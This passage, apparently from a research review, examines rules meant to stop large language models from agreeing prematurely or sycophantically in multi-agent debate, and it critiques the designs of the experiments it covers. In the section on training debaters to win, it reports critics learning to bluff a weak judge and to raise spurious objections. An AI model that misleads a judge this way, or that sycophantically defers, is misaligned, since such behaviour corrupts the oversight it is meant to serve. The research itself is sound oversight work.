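The simplest rule tells debaters to disagree. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, had two debaters argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the debate and chose the final answer. They had noticed that a model confident in its answer rarely finds a better one by reflecting on its own work, so they wanted an opponent to supply the missing objections, not to prevent sycophancy. The method worked best with a modest level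 of opposition.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) compared several debate procedures, including this one, and found that they did not reliably beat simpler methods such as a vote among independent answers. Results depended heavily on how much the prompts told debaters to agree, and more agreement sometimes raised accuracy.

One likely reason is that a dissenter is usually objecting to a correct answer. Suppose the first answer is right on 80% of questions and an opponent always objects. If the objections overturn 10% of the right answers, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points. To offset that loss, the objections must correct 40% of the wrong answers.

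*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) adds a dissenting model, the "Catfish Agent", to groups of models discussing medical cases. The dissenter adjusts its involvement to the difficulty of the case and its tone to keep the discussion constructive. Groups with this dissenter outperformed single models and other groups on nine sets of medical questions and three more that included images. Overall accuracy does not show how many correct diagnoses the dissenter overturned.

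In *Unanimously Wrong*, by contrast, the instruction to play devil's advocate had no effect. A separate participant may be harder to ignore than an instruction, but the two studies used different models and questions.

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) revise the debaters' prompts during the debate, based on how the debaters have been interacting. They object to sycophancy partly because debaters who echo each other need extra rounds to reach a consensus. This can happen when two debaters defer at the same moment, so that they swap answers and still disagree, as GPT-4o and Claude did in one of Jiang and colleagues' debates. The revised prompts raised accuracy on six sets of reasoning questions. A revised prompt may also make the question clearer, so higher accuracy alone does not show that the debaters became less sycophantic.

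*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) gives debaters a more selective instruction about when to change their answers. They must rework the key steps before reading their peers' responses, and may then consider an objection only if it identifies a particular number, formula or factual claim that is wrong. In principle, this rule separates the two kinds of flip, because it stops debaters from switching to an answer given without reasons but lets them correct an identified mistake.

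The prompt places the peers' responses above the instruction, so a model has already received them when it starts to rework the problem. Researchers could enforce the intended order by withholding the responses until the model has finished. A debater may also accept an objection that is specific but mistaken. When Hao and colleagues tested a similar instruction without using the answer key, it prevented slightly more changes from wrong answers to right ones than from right answers to wrong ones.

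Other prompts also had little effect, including Wynn and colleagues' promise of a payoff for correct answers and most of the mixed personas that Yao and colleagues tested.

### Simultaneous statements

Many oversight debates begin with simultaneous opening statements, which the debaters write before seeing each other's, so that neither can defer to the other's argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) combined this rule with a prompt that forbade AI debaters from conceding. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* wrote simultaneously in every round, because earlier experiments had shown that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

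Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, give some reason to expect less deference under this arrangement. They showed models two conflicting answers, either side by side for evaluation or with the second as a user's reply to the first. The models endorsed the user's answer more often when it came as a reply. Detailed reasoning made the reply more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did.

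The replies came from a simulated user rather than another debater, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a debate. Still, the order and framing of the answers changed how often models agreed, and argument quality cannot explain that change.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that limiting rebuttals, a possible drawback of simultaneous openings, did not make debates less useful on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge was just as accurate when the debate stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had a chance to give in to the other.

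This result may not carry over to problems where a judge needs help finding a flaw. A judge can use quotations to settle a question about a story, but may not notice a mistake in a long calculation until an opponent points it out. Simultaneous openings also don't stop a debater from refusing at the start to defend a false answer, or from conceding in later rounds.

### Hidden identities

Another rule hides who wrote each answer. The usual prompt for multi-agent debate shows a debater its own previous answer followed by its peers' answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) instead showed the debater all the answers in random order and without labels, so it could not tell which one it wrote.

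*When Identity Skews Debate* measures identity bias with a coefficient that compares a debater's tendency to follow a peer with its tendency to follow itself. The coefficient is zero when the debater favours neither. In one test, hiding identities cut it from 0.608 to 0.024. Across the models and tests, undue deference to peers was far more common than undue attachment to a debater's own answer. The models in *Who Convinced Whom?* instead gave more weight to a response presented as their own.

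The coefficient was almost bound to fall, because a debater that cannot recognise its own answer cannot favour or reject it for being its own. Whether the debater then chooses better is a separate matter. Suppose two debaters hold opposite answers, one of which is correct. Each sees both without labels and independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If they agree, the probability that they agree on the correct answer is:

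*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

Their consensus is right 50% of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 69% of the time when *p* is 0.6. Hiding identities turns each revision into a choice between arguments, so the result depends on how well the model can judge them. A debater that used to defer to its peers should make fewer harmful flips, but it may also make fewer corrective ones.

This rule does not suit a debate with assigned sides, because each debater must know which answer it is defending. Researchers can instead hide the debaters' identities from the judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) proposes an adjudicator that makes no arguments, has no position to defend, and scores each challenge and rebuttal without access to the debaters' personas.

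Ryan (2026), in *Durable Evaluation Framework*, tested a version of this idea called blind arbitration. Prompts give two models opposing standards for evaluating a question, and each model argues once without reading the other's argument. The system removes signs of the models' identities before a third model weighs the two arguments.

On 200 questions from SycophancyEval, a test of sycophancy toward users, a single model was right 18.5% of the time. Instructed opposition raised this to 29.0%, and a version of blind arbitration called DeWin reached 48.5%. These gains are much too large to be due to chance, but hiding who wrote each argument may not be the main cause. Blind arbitration also gave the models fixed, opposing standards and kept them from reading each other's arguments. A comparison in which the third model knew the writers' identities would show how much the blinding contributed.

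Another version, in which one model represented the consensus view and the other an unorthodox view, scored 53.0%. Ryan treats this score only as a check that the system works, because every question favoured the unorthodox model. A rule that favours dissent would do well on such questions even if it would also reject correct answers on others, so the test cannot show whether the rule blocks justified agreement.

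### Warnings about sycophantic peers

Instead of hiding identities, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, told debaters how sycophantic their peers were. The researchers first measured how readily each of six Qwen and Llama models gave in to a user:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without hearing anyone's opinion.
2. A simulated user endorses a wrong option, and the model says whether the user is correct.
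3. Among the questions on which the model's own answer differed from the user's, the researchers calculate how often it sided with the user.

If a model's own answer differed from the user's on 80 questions and it sided with the user on 20 of them, its score would be 25%. The researchers also used two related measures, based on agreement across all questions and on the probability the model gave to agreeing.

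They then converted the scores into labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". All six models judged whether a user's answer was correct, read their peers' verdicts alongside the labels, and revised their own verdicts over several rounds.

Labels based on the models' behaviour before discussion raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest Llama model gained the most, at 22 points. On 15 other subjects, the majority's accuracy rose by 14 points. With the labels, models changed their answers less often overall, although some switched to the correct verdict more often.

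However, the user was wrong on every question, so a model that always rejected the user's answer would have scored 100%. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing sycophantic agents as more likely to have validated "the user's incorrect stance" in the past. Randomly assigned labels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though by less than the real ones, so some of the benefit probably came from a general warning about users rather than from knowing which peers to distrust.

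Influence within the group did not closely follow the labels either. Kasprova and colleagues measured influence by how often each model switched to a verdict that a given peer had just held. Llama-8B's share of the influence over Llama-3B fell from 21% to 10% once the models had labels. But Llama-3B remained the largest influence on Qwen-14B, at 27%. Qwen-14B had agreed with wrong users most often before the discussions, yet its influence over three of the other five models grew.

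Because the user was always wrong, every corrective flip moved away from the user's position and every harmful flip towards it. The experiment shows that the labels can help models resist a false claim, but it didn't test whether they would also make models reject a true one.

The researchers present it as an advantage that the scores do not require correct answers, but their experiment used an answer key to make sure that the user was wrong. Real users are often right, and a model that corrected its own mistake after hearing from one would get a higher sycophancy score. Without some knowledge of who is right, researchers could not tell from the score whether a model had deferred to the user or learned from them.

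### Training debaters to win

Unlike a prompt, training can penalize concessions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael first trained a small Llama model to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had copies of the model debate 1,252 questions, with each copy defending an assigned answer. At each turn by the debater in training, the program sampled two speeches and played out the debate from both. The reward was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, and training made the speech that led to the higher reward more likely.

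The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model trained only by imitation. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

A concession would normally lower the judge's confidence in the debater's side, so this reward should discourage it. But Arnesen and colleagues do not report how often debaters conceded before or after training. There may have been few concessions to remove, since Khan and colleagues had found them rare on questions from the same kind of story test. The model may also have learned to defend its side by imitating earlier debates, before the competitive training began.

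The judge may instead have improved because it saw more evidence. The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-trained model. The judge's accuracy under different procedures also suggests that rebuttals contributed little:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant defending an assigned answer | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
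| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate's advantage over a single consultant came mostly from the judge hearing a case for each answer. The judge's tendency to agree could have made that advantage look larger. Before the researchers retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time.

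Kenton and colleagues offer better evidence that a competitive reward reduces agreement, because their critics largely stopped conceding as training went on. The researchers saw this change in transcripts but did not count concessions, so its size is unknown.

The reward discouraged honest agreement as well as unreasoned agreement. In one debate well into training, the generator correctly found that a geometric sequence problem had two solutions, 64 and 1/4, but the critic claimed that the generator had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection, but a weaker judge might have accepted it.

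When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critics relied heavily on bluffs. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy close to the level the generator reached with the normal judge and no reply. The generator also became more aggressive in these replies, using capital letters and making accusations against the critic, so the gain did not come from a more honest exchange.

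It might be better to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by agreeing or objecting. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key. Critics learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded for that alone, but they learned only slowly to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard to change. This reward also requires known answers, which an overseer of very capable models would often lack.

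Training can improve solutions while making the debate less honest. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on simpler mathematics problems in which the generator's solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Greater accuracy in the generator or the judge therefore does not show that debaters have stopped agreeing without reason, or that they still agree when they should.

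### A checklist for a valid test

A test of any rule against premature agreement should meet these conditions:

1. Record each debater's independent answer before it reads another answer or receives a side. Without such a record, nobody could tell why a debater in the NYU code debates argued for its opponent's answer.

2. Include a no-peer control, repeated several times if possible. Without one, Hao and colleagues would have greatly overstated the influence of peers.

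3. Count concessions with and without the rule, and separate harmful flips from corrective ones. Hao and colleagues' instruction to look for a specific fault reduced both, which a count of harmful flips alone would have hidden. The count should also cover debaters who simply stop arguing, as GPT-4o mini did in Ko and Geiping's debates.

4. Report results separately for questions on which the debaters initially disagreed. Hao and colleagues' copies agreed from the start on most questions, so an overall score would understate a rule's effect on their disputes.

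5. Include cases in which agreement is correct. The user was always wrong in the experiment by Kasprova and colleagues, and the unorthodox side always had the advantage in Ryan's, so both tests could reward a debater or judge that rejected every claim put to it.
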